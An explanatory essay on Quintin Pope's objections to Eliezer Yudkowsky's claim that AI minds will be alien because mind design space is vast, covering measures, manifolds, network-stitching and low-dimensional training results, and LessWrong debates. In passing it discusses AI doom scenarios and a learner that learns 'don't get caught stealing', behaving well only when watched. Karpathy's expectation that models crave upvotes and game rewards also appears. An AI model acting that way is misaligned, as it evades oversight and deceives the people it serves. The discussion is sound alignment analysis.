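# Quintin Pope's critique of the argument that AI minds will be alien because the space of possible minds is vast

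## The claim that the space of possible minds is vast

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. Writers on artificial intelligence usually picture each mind as a point in this space, with the distance between two points representing how much the minds differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human minds take up a tiny part of the space, and others have inferred from this that AI will be alien to us. "Alien" in this debate means different from humans in values and motives, so a machine could have superhuman abilities or very odd inner workings without being alien.

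Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and founder of the discussion site LessWrong, is probably the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone if people keep building it as they do now. Quintin Pope also works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) but is far less worried. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (March 2023), Pope put the chance of doom at around 5% and went through a long interview with Yudkowsky claim by claim. He called the interview's picture of a vast mind space "extremely misleading", arguing that the minds people can actually build form a small set and that training on human data makes those minds more like ours.

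### The map of minds

The usual source for this claim is Yudkowsky's June 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, though Aaron Sloman had proposed studying the space of possible minds in 1984 (Yampolskiy 2014, *The Universe of Minds*). Yudkowsky calls the question of what AIs will be like a trick question. He argues that humans form a natural class because they all share one brain architecture, while "AI" covers more or less all other possible minds, which makes it about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck. Any two AI designs, he writes, might resemble each other less than you resemble a petunia.

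The petunia comparison rests on ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Once many genes depend on a part, evolution can hardly change it, so all life on Earth shares a good deal of machinery, whereas two AI designs need not share any. In the comments under the 2008 post, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but thought this a bad argument for it. Every English document contains the word "the", he argued, but it doesn't follow that two novels from different countries might differ more than *Hamlet* differs from a restaurant menu. Shared building blocks are weak evidence that the things built from them are alike. Another commenter asked where cats go on the map and guessed near humans, since cats also have an amygdala and a prefrontal cortex. That answer is sensible if distance means difference in anatomy but may not be if it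 means difference in motives, and the post gives no rule for measuring either.

On the map, all humans fit into one small dot. The dot sits inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than us but still recognisably people. The ellipse sits inside a larger volume of posthuman minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds minds-in-general. The sphere is inside a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes processes like natural selection that produce complex designs but aren't minds.

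*Mind design space is wide*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, has the same dot and estimates the number of possible designs. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs.

### A warning, a logical point and a forecast

People have used this vastness to support three different claims, and it supports them very unequally.

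One is a warning against generalising about AIs. Arbital compares this to imagining AIs as a strange tribe across the river and asking about the tribe's customs, when the answer to most such questions depends on the AI's design. Yudkowsky calls the warning the main moral of the 2008 post. He thinks people break the rule mostly by imagining what they would do in the machine's place, which gives an answer that is "generally wrong". The warning is hard to object to, but it applies as much to the claim that AIs as such will be alien as to the claim that they will be kind. Instead of generalising, Yudkowsky recommends asking what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do.

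Yudkowsky also distinguishes claims about all minds from claims about some. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he writes, a claim about every mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. (The figure is loose because not every string of bits encodes a mind, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.) A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, and in so large a space one should expect counterexamples to almost any that logic doesn't guarantee.

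The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the idea similarly, with a graph whose axes are intelligence and motivation. Each point represents a logically possible agent, subject to some weak constraints, so high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Arbital draws the hopeful conclusion that even if most designs have some property we dislike, perhaps a special design lacks it. These claims are about which minds could exist and don't address how likely anyone is to build them.

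The forecast that AI minds will be alien infers what the AIs people make will be like from the size of the space of possible minds. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which dates from 2013 and may not represent MIRI's current views, relies on almost nothing else. It argues that we have no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to have motives like ours, because human minds are only "a tiny dot" among all possible mind designs, and the complex motives of humans and other mammals are unlikely to appear in very different kinds of minds. The FAQ allows one exception, whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. An emulation would belong to the same vast space as every other mind, so if nobody expects it to be alien, that is because of how people would make it. This suggests that the size of the space alone doesn't show that a mind will be alien.

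Yudkowsky returned to the picture in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, in the interview that Pope went through. When a host asked why an AI couldn't be nice to us, Yudkowsky answered that the space of minds is very wide. He described a giant sphere with all the humans in one tiny corner, "basically the same make and model of car", running the same engine under slightly different paint. He added that the sphere also contains minds as nice as humans, and nicer ones, and that the trouble is that nobody knows how to reach in and pick one out. His argument in the interview therefore depends partly on the size of the space and partly on this claim about engineering.

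### What the forecast needs

Written out in steps, the forecast is:

1. The space of possible minds is vast, and human minds fill a tiny part of it.
2. Most of the minds in it have values and motives unlike ours.
3. The methods by which people will build powerful AI are likely to produce one of those minds.
4. So the powerful AI that people build will probably be alien.

The FAQ passage states the first premise and something close to the second, then goes straight to the conclusion. It skips the premise about methods, and without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow, however large the space is. Someone who could establish that premise on other grounds would hardly need the claim that the space is vast.

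A set's size alone doesn't determine probabilities. Those also require a measure, a rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to parts of the set. For example, ten coin tosses have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, and exactly one is all heads, whether or not the coin is fair. If the coin is fair, that sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, the probability is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

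Arbital's billion yes-or-no choices have the same form. A billion tosses of the weighted coin will almost certainly give about 99% heads, and in practice never all heads. There are roughly 2^81,000,000 sequences with about 99% heads, a vanishing fraction of the 2^1,000,000,000 possible sequences. So a process can produce results from a tiny part of the space almost every time.

The phrase "most minds" is even harder to interpret if the space of minds is infinite. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs and gives a short proof that there are infinitely many. Given a mind whose favourite number is N, one can make a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and repeat this without end. This works for humanlike and alien minds alike, so there are infinitely many of each, and counting can't show which kind is more common. Giving every program the same probability doesn't work either, because the probabilities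 must add up to 1. Any equal probability above zero would add up to infinity over the whole list, and a probability of zero would add up to zero. Some programs therefore have to be more likely than others, and anyone who argues that most minds are alien has to specify which.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), the AI researcher Goertzel complained that nobody at the institute, now called MIRI, had set out a clear argument for its fears, and reconstructed one. In this reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably end up with "an architecture drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures", which don't fit human values well enough for humanity to survive. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but didn't accept them.

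The subject came up again in 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. In a passage that the draft essay *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes, Goertzel recalled Anna Salamon arguing that a mind picked at random from mind space has "effectively zero" chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He wanted to build one with a roughly humanlike architecture and raise it with care. Both accounts of the random-draw argument come from an opponent, so they may be cruder than what people at the institute believed.

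The question closest to Pope's came from a LessWrong commenter. In June 2012 MinibearRex (2012) reopened Yudkowsky's post for discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*. A user, stcredzero, replied that the set of possible AIs contains the set of evolved intelligences, which contains the set of human ones, and asked where the AIs that people could practically invent soon would fall. Possible AIs are practically boundless, stcredzero argued, but what a few tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce is "distinctly finite". stcredzero added that these few points might still be spread over a large region, a qualification that deserves more attention than it got. Another user, Maelin, wondered how far the inventable AIs overlap with the evolved intelligences and could think of no compelling argument either way.

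Further down the same thread, wedrifid wrote that the odds of getting an AI that tortures simulated people have almost nothing to do with its share of mind space, because such an AI would result from a deliberate choice or a small error in aiming for a friendly AI. This also counts against optimism, since builders who aim for a humanlike mind can miss, and some of the worst minds may be close to human ones.

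Yudkowsky's argument for the premise about methods doesn't depend on the size of the space. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only to copy their genes, but the result was humans, who want many other things and use contraception. He expects AI training to go wrong in a similar way, or a stranger one. Pope rejects the analogy because evolution could shape only our learning process and reward circuitry, whereas AI training acts directly on a system's values and thinking.

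More recently, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also started from the vast space but made an argument that doesn't depend on its size. *The space of minds* (2025) describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space, then compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. Evolution gave animals strong drives for survival and status. Language models are shaped mostly by imitating human text, and then by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score) and selection for users' approval. Karpathy expects these pressures to give the models an urge to work out what a task rewards and a craving for upvotes, though he grants that human writing still roots them in our kind of intelligence.

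### How training picks one solution out of many

A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its output for each input. Engineers usually start with random weights and adjust them automatically with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD measures the network's error on a small random sample of the data, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that does. In symbols, the step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η*g*, where *g* is the slope of the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step a huge number of times.

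The result of training depends on the data distribution, meaning the kinds of examples in the training data and how often each occurs, and on the learner's inductive bias. Many different solutions usually fit the same data, and inductive bias is the learner's tendency to arrive at some of them rather than others.

MIRI's FAQ has a parable that shows both. Researchers take 100 photos of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 100 photos of plain trees. They train a machine on half of each set and test it on the other half, and it classifies every photo correctly. On new photos it does badly. The tank photos were all taken on cloudy days and the tree photos on sunny ones, and the machine had learned to recognise clouds. The rules "say tank if there is a tank" and "say tank if the sky is grey" give the same answers for all 200 photos, but different answers for a tank in sunshine. The test couldn't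 reveal this difference because the test photos had the same distribution as the training photos.

The FAQ uses the story to argue that a machine trained on human moral judgements might learn the wrong principle, which is a fair warning. But the machine wasn't picking at random either. It learned a simple rule, though the wrong one. If it had picked uniformly at random from all the ways of labelling the 200 photos that fit the first 100, its chance of getting the other 100 right would have been 1 in 2^100.

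If that network were trained a thousand times from different random starting weights, the share of runs that ended with the cloud rule would estimate the probability that training produces that rule. This probability depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and the photos, not on how many rules one could have written down. A forecast about AI minds needs a probability of this kind, and Pope's case against Yudkowsky is mostly an attempt to describe it for a powerful AI trained on human writing.

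## Pope's argument that the minds we can build form a small set

Pope's reply takes up a few paragraphs of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* and starts from Yudkowsky's giant sphere. Real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere, Pope argues. They look more like a sparse hairball, a tangle of thin strands with "vast gulfs of empty space" between them, and Pope expects powerful minds to form the same sort of pattern. As premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

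1. Real-world data in high dimensions lie on thin manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. So do the powerful intelligences that people could build soon.
2. Few learning processes can produce a powerful mind in real-world conditions. Evolution and AI researchers arrived at very similar ones, which train a model of the environment mostly by prediction and add a little reinforcement learning.
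3. Once someone has chosen the learning process and the data, the resulting mind has little freedom left to vary.
4. Few data distributions could train a powerful AI in the near future. Most of them come from human text, chiefly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Pope offers only a vague proportionality for the volume of the resulting set. Going by the premises, it should be something like this:

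volume of buildable minds ∝ (learning processes that work) × (data distributions available) × (freedom left once both are chosen)

Pope concludes that the set of minds we can build is vastly more compact than mind design space and that its members are more like humans than one would expect. Pope also concludes that these minds differ from each other more because of their data than because of their architecture or training method. People's lives differ a great deal, and most powerful AIs would get much of their data from people, so humans should be spread widely through the set instead of sitting in one dot, as they do on Yudkowsky's map.

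Pope ranks data above architecture because learning processes are much simpler than data. The inventors of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, designed it for language, but with almost no changes it can learn to recognise images, play games and process audio. This is good evidence that data determine what a network knows about. But a simple part of a system can still have a large effect. If a programmer flips one sign in the code that computes the reward, the same data will train a system to seek what it would otherwise have avoided.

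### Whether minds lie on a manifold

A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Random pixel values almost always produce noise. If someone photographs a face as it turns from left to right, the pictures trace a curve, because the angle of the head alone determines every pixel. If the brightness of the lamp changes too, the curve becomes a surface. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to locate a point on it, is two. Photographs lie on thin manifolds because relatively few facts about the scene and the camera determine the whole picture.

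The corresponding claim about minds is less clear. Nobody has a large collection of powerful minds to measure, and nobody has said what the coordinates would be. They can't simply be weights, since two networks of different sizes don't have the same list of weights, and a brain has none in that sense. So the premise is really an inference that a process with few free choices will give a thin set of results, rather than an observation about minds. That inference seems reasonable, but the other premises have to show that the choices are few, so the hairball adds little evidence of its own.

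A set that is small in volume can also contain points that are far apart. Suppose a piece of a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 runs the full length in 3 dimensions and a tenth of the length in the other 97. The piece has only 10^−97 of the cube's volume, but the typical distance between two random points falls only from about 4.1 in the cube to about 0.8 in the piece. Pope rightly warns against using the size of mind space to judge how similar two minds are, and the warning also applies when the set of minds is small.

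### How alike brains and language models are

Pope is a leading researcher behind shard theory. Daniel Filan introduced Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) and described the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The claim that brains and language models learn in similar ways is therefore central to Pope's wider view, and Pope gives two main reasons for it in the post.

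Pope gives two reasons to think the minds we can build form a small set. One is that the researchers who built language models were mostly looking for learning processes that do well at language, rather than trying to copy the brain, and Pope thinks there aren't many such processes. The other is that people had tried many alternatives by 2023, and Pope reports that most don't work very well. He lists eleven, including networks that edit their own weights, architectures found by simulated evolution and training rules modelled on biological neurons. The eleventh, which mixes reinforcement learning with having the model rewrite its own training data, became Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The list is decent evidence of what human researchers could get to work with the computers of the time, but weaker evidence of what they might find later.

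The two searches also weren't fully independent. Artificial neurons began as simplified models of real ones, and reinforcement learning drew heavily on the psychology of animal learning. The agreement between evolution and engineering is still interesting, but some of it exists because engineers started with ideas from biology and psychology.

In a later edit to the post, Pope compares the two kinds of learner in more detail:

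| Role | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connectome (the pattern of connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons and synapses | Activations |

This similarity is at the level of general principles. Pope writes that every existing learning process has these three levels, "whether human, animal or AI", so the table fits a crocodile about as well as a person. It can't by itself show that a language model's values will be close to ours.

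The comparison is weaker for values, where the details matter more. Pope grants that the genome directly wires a few circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. It also influences people's values through their reward circuits. Ordinary language-model training has no counterpart to hunger or the pleasure of company unless a developer adds one.

Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, has suggested that the brain's built-in guidance may go much further. According to Web Directions' summary of *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, evolution may have given different brain areas their own complex loss functions (measures of error that training tries to reduce) that switch on at different stages of development. This might help explain how brains learn from so much less data than language models do. It's only a hypothesis, but if it's right,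 "prediction plus a little reinforcement learning" leaves out much of what distinguishes human learning. "A little" is also out of date, since developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

### Stitching networks together

Pope cites two papers for the claim that the learning process and data largely determine what kind of mind results. Pope takes both to imply that separately trained models have similar internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode their inputs.

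Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, address a practical problem with networks that have an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list into an answer. If someone trains the same network twice from different random weights, the encoder from one run usually won't work with the decoder from the other. But the two sets of encodings often have the same layout and differ only in orientation and scale, like two maps of a town drawn at different scales with north at different edges.

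Their solution was to describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If *e*(*x*) is the encoding of an input *x* and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are the anchors, the new description is

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*ₙ))),

where each entry is the cosine of the angle between two encodings. Rotating or rescaling all the encodings leaves these angles unchanged. A decoder trained on such descriptions can then take input from an encoder it has never been paired with, without further training. This is the stitching that Pope refers to.

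The method works surprisingly well, though imperfectly. The team tested it on two sets of word encodings, FastText and Word2Vec, which other researchers had built from different texts. A word's raw encodings in the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. With 300 anchors, this rose to 0.86. In another test, the team took a decoder trained to sort English Amazon reviews into good and bad and gave it encodings from networks for other languages. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

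| Encoder's language | Raw encodings | Relative to anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 90 |
| Spanish | 44 | 83 |
| French | 54 | 78 |
| Japanese | 49 | 66 |

Performance drops more between some architectures. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one decoder scored 73 with RexNet, the encoder it was trained with, but only 37 with the encoder of a vision transformer. Pope's summary, that stitching works across the same or similar architectures and data, is fair if a drop of that size still counts as working.

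Another result from Moschella and colleagues supports Pope more strongly. They trained about 2,000 networks with different settings to classify the nodes of a graph, and compared each network's representations with those of a network that did the task well. The more accurate networks tended to have representations more similar to that network's. This suggests that competence itself leads to similar representations, at least on that task.

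Similar representations don't imply similar values, because two systems can represent the world in the same way and pursue opposite goals. Stitching is possible because one encoder can serve many decoders. The same encoding of a review could go to a decoder that picks out the kindest reviews or to one that picks out the cruellest, and the choice of decoder wouldn't change how similar the encodings are.

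Pope could reply that a system must be able to represent something before it can value it. Elsewhere in the post, Pope argues that humans are indifferent to spreading their genes partly because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. An AI trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values, which removes one obstacle to its sharing them but doesn't ensure that it will.

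### The network with 40 parameters

Pope takes the more striking number from the other paper, a 2023 journal article by Li, Tan and colleagues titled *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True*. He summarizes it as showing that one can train an ImageNet classifier while adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. The work first appeared as a 2021 preprint, *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*.

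Each of the 40 parameters sets how far the network's weights move together in one direction, rather than setting a single weight. To find the directions, Li and colleagues first trained the whole network normally for 50 or 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and saved all the weights after each one. They then calculated the 40 directions in which the saved weights had varied most. Finally, they reset the network to its starting weights and trained it again, allowing the weights to move only in those directions. The weights were always *w*₀ + *Pz*, where *w*₀ is the starting point, the columns of *P* are the 40 directions, and *z* is the list of 40 numbers that training could change. For a network of 28.5 million weights, *P* contains 40 × 28.5 million, or 1.14 billion, numbers.

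In the 2021 version of the paper, the 28.5-million-weight network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rather than on ImageNet. Ordinary training reached 58.4% accuracy after 50 epochs and 68.9% after 200. Training in only the 40 directions taken from the first 50 epochs reached 68.7%. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used a different network, ResNet18, and 120 directions, and got 69.7% against 69.8% for ordinary training. Pope seems to have merged the two experiments, but this hardly affects his argument, since 120 is also a tiny number of directions.

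Fifty points always fit in a flat space of at most 49 dimensions, however many weights the network has, so it isn't surprising that 40 directions cover most of a path recorded at 50 points. It is more interesting that those directions led to a much better solution than the first run had reached by then. But where the directions come from matters more than their number. On a smaller network with 78,330 weights, 15 directions taken from an earlier run gave 85% accuracy, whereas an earlier method with 7,982 random directions gave 58%. The choice of directions already contained much of what the network needed to learn, and finding them took a training run.

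Pope writes that the technique would give a manifold of possible "minds" with 40 dimensions or fewer. That limit applies to one starting point and one set of directions. A different random start could give a different manifold, and the experiments always restarted from the same weights, so they don't show how much separate runs overlap. Pope grants that ordinary training is much less restrictive, but still expects its results to have tiny intrinsic dimension.

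Success with few parameters may even be a sign that there are very many solutions. Larsen and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* that training in so few dimensions works because the set of weights with low error is very large, in a geometric sense they define.

In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly hit a given plane somewhere, but will almost certainly miss a given line. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a network with 62,006 weights reached 90% of its usual accuracy in random subspaces of 2,900 dimensions. If the good solutions formed something like a flat sheet, the sheet would need about 59,000 dimensions for random subspaces that small to hit it reliably.

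This doesn't refute Pope, because networks with different weights can do the same thing. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's list of weights but doesn't change its outputs. A huge set of solutions could therefore contain only a few kinds of behaviour, and the number 40 isn't evidence either way. Stitching is the better of Pope's two examples because it compares how networks encode their inputs.

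Later work on small subspaces is mixed. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025) examines the few directions in which the error curves most sharply. SGD's steps mostly point along these directions, which Li and colleagues had cited as agreeing with their result. But when training is restricted to those directions, the error stops falling. Li and colleagues used a different subspace, so their result stands, but SGD's steps can point mostly along a few directions even if the learning doesn't happen there.

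*Deep Neural Networks Converge to Universal Low-Dimensional Subspaces Across Diverse Tasks* comes closer to supporting Pope's argument. According to lukeplato's summary, the study covered over 1,100 models and found shared directions across tasks and random starts. However, some of those models were small add-ons to a single base model, Mistral-7B, and would have had a lot in common anyway.

### Volume without a measure

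Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has written with Pope against counting arguments, objects to any talk of how big mind space is. In a comment asking people to stop calling it "enormously broad", Belrose wrote, "How have you established a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary?" In another discussion, Belrose added that infinitely many measures are possible, so people would still have to argue about which is a good one.

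The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is added. If the chord's two endpoints are picked at random, the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. All three methods are "random", so the probability is not defined until one of them is specified.

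In the comments, someone objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure that didn't have a lot of specific information built into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. As with the weighted coin, a selection process can easily produce animals with legs, even though very few possible DNA sequences would produce them. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they resemble how training works, and is as sceptical of confident optimists as of confident pessimists.

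Belrose's objection has some force against Pope too, because "true volume" and "vastly more compact" are also claims about size. But it doesn't undermine all of Pope's argument. Smoothly stretching or bending a space doesn't change the intrinsic dimension of a curve or surface inside it, and a surface inside a solid has zero volume under any measure that spreads smoothly through the solid. So if buildable minds form a lower-dimensional manifold in mind space, Pope can call them a negligible part of that space without choosing among such measures.

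Pope's claim that humans are widely spread within the set is easier to challenge, because it depends on which traits the axes measure and how much weight each one gets. Humans are far apart in which languages they speak and what they know about plumbing, but nearly all of them are close together in whether they mind being in pain or care what happens to their children. This debate is about values and motives, so the second kind of trait is more relevant, and it supports Yudkowsky's depiction of humans as a dot more than Pope allows.

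The probability that real training will produce each kind of mind isn't an arbitrary measure, though it is hard to estimate. Pope comes close to using it when he speaks of the distribution of powerful intelligences "that we could build in the near future", which is an advantage over the sphere.

Belrose suggests that systems trained on similar data may converge on similar concepts and values, much as unrelated species can evolve similar features. Belrose describes the data as "dripping with human values and concepts". The stitching experiments support this fairly well for concepts. Human writing also contains human values, including dishonest and cruel ones, but neither of Pope's two papers tested which of these values, if any, a system trained on that writing would adopt.

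## Whether a small set of minds is a human-like one

A tiny set can still contain points that are far apart. The diagonal of a cube, for example, has no volume but joins two of its most distant corners. So even if Pope is right that the set of buildable minds is small, some of those minds could be very unlike ours. To conclude that the set lies near human minds, he also needs the premise that human data makes AIs more like us.

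### Forty dimensions

Vaniver, a LessWrong user, raised this problem in a comment on *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Vaniver agreed with Pope about how manifolds work but didn't think this conflicted much with Yudkowsky's view. Vaniver took Yudkowsky's line about humans being one make of car in different paint to mean that human minds have a small intrinsic dimension. Taken literally, that dimension would be three, since three numbers specify a colour. If mind space has 40 intrinsic dimensions, and humans are identical on 37 and vary on three, "we have basically the Yudkowskian picture". Vaniver added that the picture would be "comically wrong" with 40 million dimensions, but that Yudkowsky probably didn't mean that.

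Pope replied that this was why he had emphasised data. He argued that architecture and training method contribute relatively little information to a mind, so training on human data can bring an AI surprisingly close to us even if it lacks many quirks of the brain. He granted that there are "huge gaps" between a language model's training data and whatever human brains in effect minimise, but he thought an AI could feasibly get very close to humans on the dimensions that matter for values and behaviour.

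Some invented numbers help to show what this reply needs. Suppose each of the 40 dimensions is a trait with a value between 0 and 1, and that the values are independent and uniformly random. Two random values of one trait differ by 1/6 on average, after squaring, so two minds that can differ on *k* traits are typically √(*k*/6) apart. (This is the root-mean-square distance, and it treats the 37 values that humans share as random draws too.)

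| Pair of minds | Traits on which they can differ | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3 | 0.71 |
| A human and a random mind | 40 | 2.58 |
| A human and an AI to which human data have given 30 of the 37 shared human traits | 10 | 1.29 |

Human data have halved the overall distance, which seems to support Pope, but the AI could still be alien in the sense that matters here. Suppose five of the 37 shared traits describe what a mind cares about. If the data supply all five, the AI matches humans exactly on them. If all five are among the seven that the data leave free, the distance on those traits alone is √(5/6), or about 0.91, which is no better than for a random mind.

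Another commenter made a similar objection without the numbers, arguing that the likely minds might still include far more than "basically human" ones, and that a mind's values matter more than its architecture. Pope answered that he had meant his set of likely minds to include values. He added that his own drawing of mind space shows some separate clusters of AI minds far from any human. So he doesn't claim that every mind we could build would be close to ours, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky partly about how likely we are to build one in those clusters.

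A third commenter suggested ignoring the absolute size of mind space and comparing two smaller sets, the minds we could build and the ones among them that have human values. The comparison is easiest in bits:

bits needed = log₂(size of buildable set ÷ size of the part with human values)

If 1 buildable mind in 1,024 has human values, for example, developers have to supply 10 bits of information beyond what it takes to build a mind. The commenter expected Common Crawl to lower the number of bits, because human values are somewhere in that text and developers would only have to point to them. But the pointer might still need many bits, and it isn't clear how to construct one. The share of buildable minds that have human values seems to me the right ratio to argue about, but not one to state precisely, since the "size" of a set of minds still requires a measure.

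### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Pope's post but didn't discuss manifolds. He called the post "kinda long" and asked Pope for its strongest part, so he could judge whether the rest was likely to hold up. He also wondered why Pope had answered an off-the-cuff podcast instead of Yudkowsky's more detailed writing. Pope named the passage on whether current AIs improve themselves, where he was "pretty sure" Yudkowsky was "just wrong", and said he would most like a response on evolution.

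Yudkowsky answered only the point about self-improvement. He wrote that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it after training. Pope added this correction to the post and argued that the corrected claim was also wrong, since developers can build systems that keep learning while in use. Vaniver told Yudkowsky that the manifold passage would have been the stronger choice, but repeated that it didn't obviously contradict Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky didn't address that passage in any of his replies in the thread.

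A LessWrong commenter later recalled that Yudkowsky had called Vaniver's answers "pretty decent" and that Yudkowsky and Pope had also argued at some length on Twitter. If the recollection is accurate, Yudkowsky may well accept that buildable minds have few intrinsic dimensions and think his car analogy still holds. In that case, his argument depends even less on the vastness of mind space than the podcast suggested.

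### One punishment, two lessons

A better argument for alien AI is that two learners with different inductive biases can train on the same data, do equally well on it, and end up with different goals. This argument doesn't involve drawing minds at random.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". In an account Alexander attributes to psychologists, most people learn some of both and acquire a genuine aversion to theft, while a few, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the parents wouldn't find out, and the parents can't punish a theft they never discover. The punishments alone therefore can't determine which rule the child learns, so it must also depend on something about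 the child.

One commenter on Pope's post thought that pets also differ in what they learn from being scolded. The commenter once told a dog to do something, not knowing that its owner had forbidden it, and the dog was miserable even though the owner was in another country. The commenter's cat knows that people object to it stealing food, but does it whenever nobody is looking. The difference might be because dogs live in packs with shared rules, while cats often live alone. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate how much a learner's makeup can affect the lesson it takes from a scolding.

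Yudkowsky doubts that a huge artificial neural network trained on a loss function would generalise as most children do, and mentions "don't steal" in particular. In the same comments, Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, agreed that such a network wouldn't be a literal human but called Yudkowsky's claim "a very strong conclusion, relative to available data". Turner wrote that a good argument for it would need a lot of technical reasoning about the inductive biases of SGD on large language models, and that Yudkowsky mostly offers analogies. Turner compared Yudkowsky's argument to claiming that a machine can't fly unless it closely resembles a bird.

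One commenter replied that the fair comparison is with flying *as birds do*, which aeroplanes don't. The commenter thought a mind might need to be quite similar to ours to think the way we do, but granted that it probably wouldn't need to be to pursue the same ends. That concession helps Turner's argument more than the correction hurts it, because people need an AI not to steal when nobody is watching, even if its reasons aren't human ones. But Turner's complaint also applies to optimists. If nobody has the technical account of what SGD would learn from the punishments, we should be unsure which rule an AI will learn, and I don't see how we could then be confident that it will learn "don't steal".

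### Is it enough that the biases differ?

Pope defended his view on this point in April 2023, in a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger had imagined drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. He argued that if we knew only that the plan would achieve something like whole brain emulation, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

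Pope objected that one can describe any training process as random sampling from some prior, meaning the probabilities of different results before training on the data. He argued that to support a forecast of doom, one has to describe an AI's prior and how it differs from that of human learning. A user called dxu asked whether the existence of a difference was enough. The user reasoned that if an AI's inductive bias differs from ours in some arbitrary way, we shouldn't expect it to come up with the same kinds of plans, even if we can't describe the difference.

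Pope answered that humans also differ in their inductive biases, yet mostly don't end up with alien values. Even split-brain patients, who have lost the main connection between the halves of their brains, don't become alien, he argued. He added that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases. The patients are a weak test, because they have human reward circuits and many had formed their values before surgery. But Pope is right that "different" doesn't imply "alien". Whether a different mind is alien depends on how large the difference is and whether it affects values.

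Another participant tried to improve Bensinger's argument by saying that human plans reflect many peculiarities of our biology and culture, and that large neural networks differ from us far more than any two humans differ from each other. They thought that even real aliens, if they grew up on Earth watching our television, would be more like us than language models are. Someone else disagreed, saying that language models are distillations of human thought and so "extremely human", but that this did not make them safe.

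dxu replied that learning from similar data with a similar objective can't be sufficient, because that description also fits AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that predicts its observations and plans to maximise a reward, and it doesn't think at all like a person. The defender of human-like language models then made a useful concession. Two AIXI agents could have exactly the same model of the world but different reward functions, and might end up killing each other.

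Pope's own summary was surprisingly cautious. He expected a full review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for the view that brains and artificial networks converge in their inductive biases. He didn't think any extreme position was warranted, and he called the implications for alignment murky. I find this summary more persuasive than his original post, but it falls far short of showing that the minds we can build have values close to ours.

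### What human text can and can't supply

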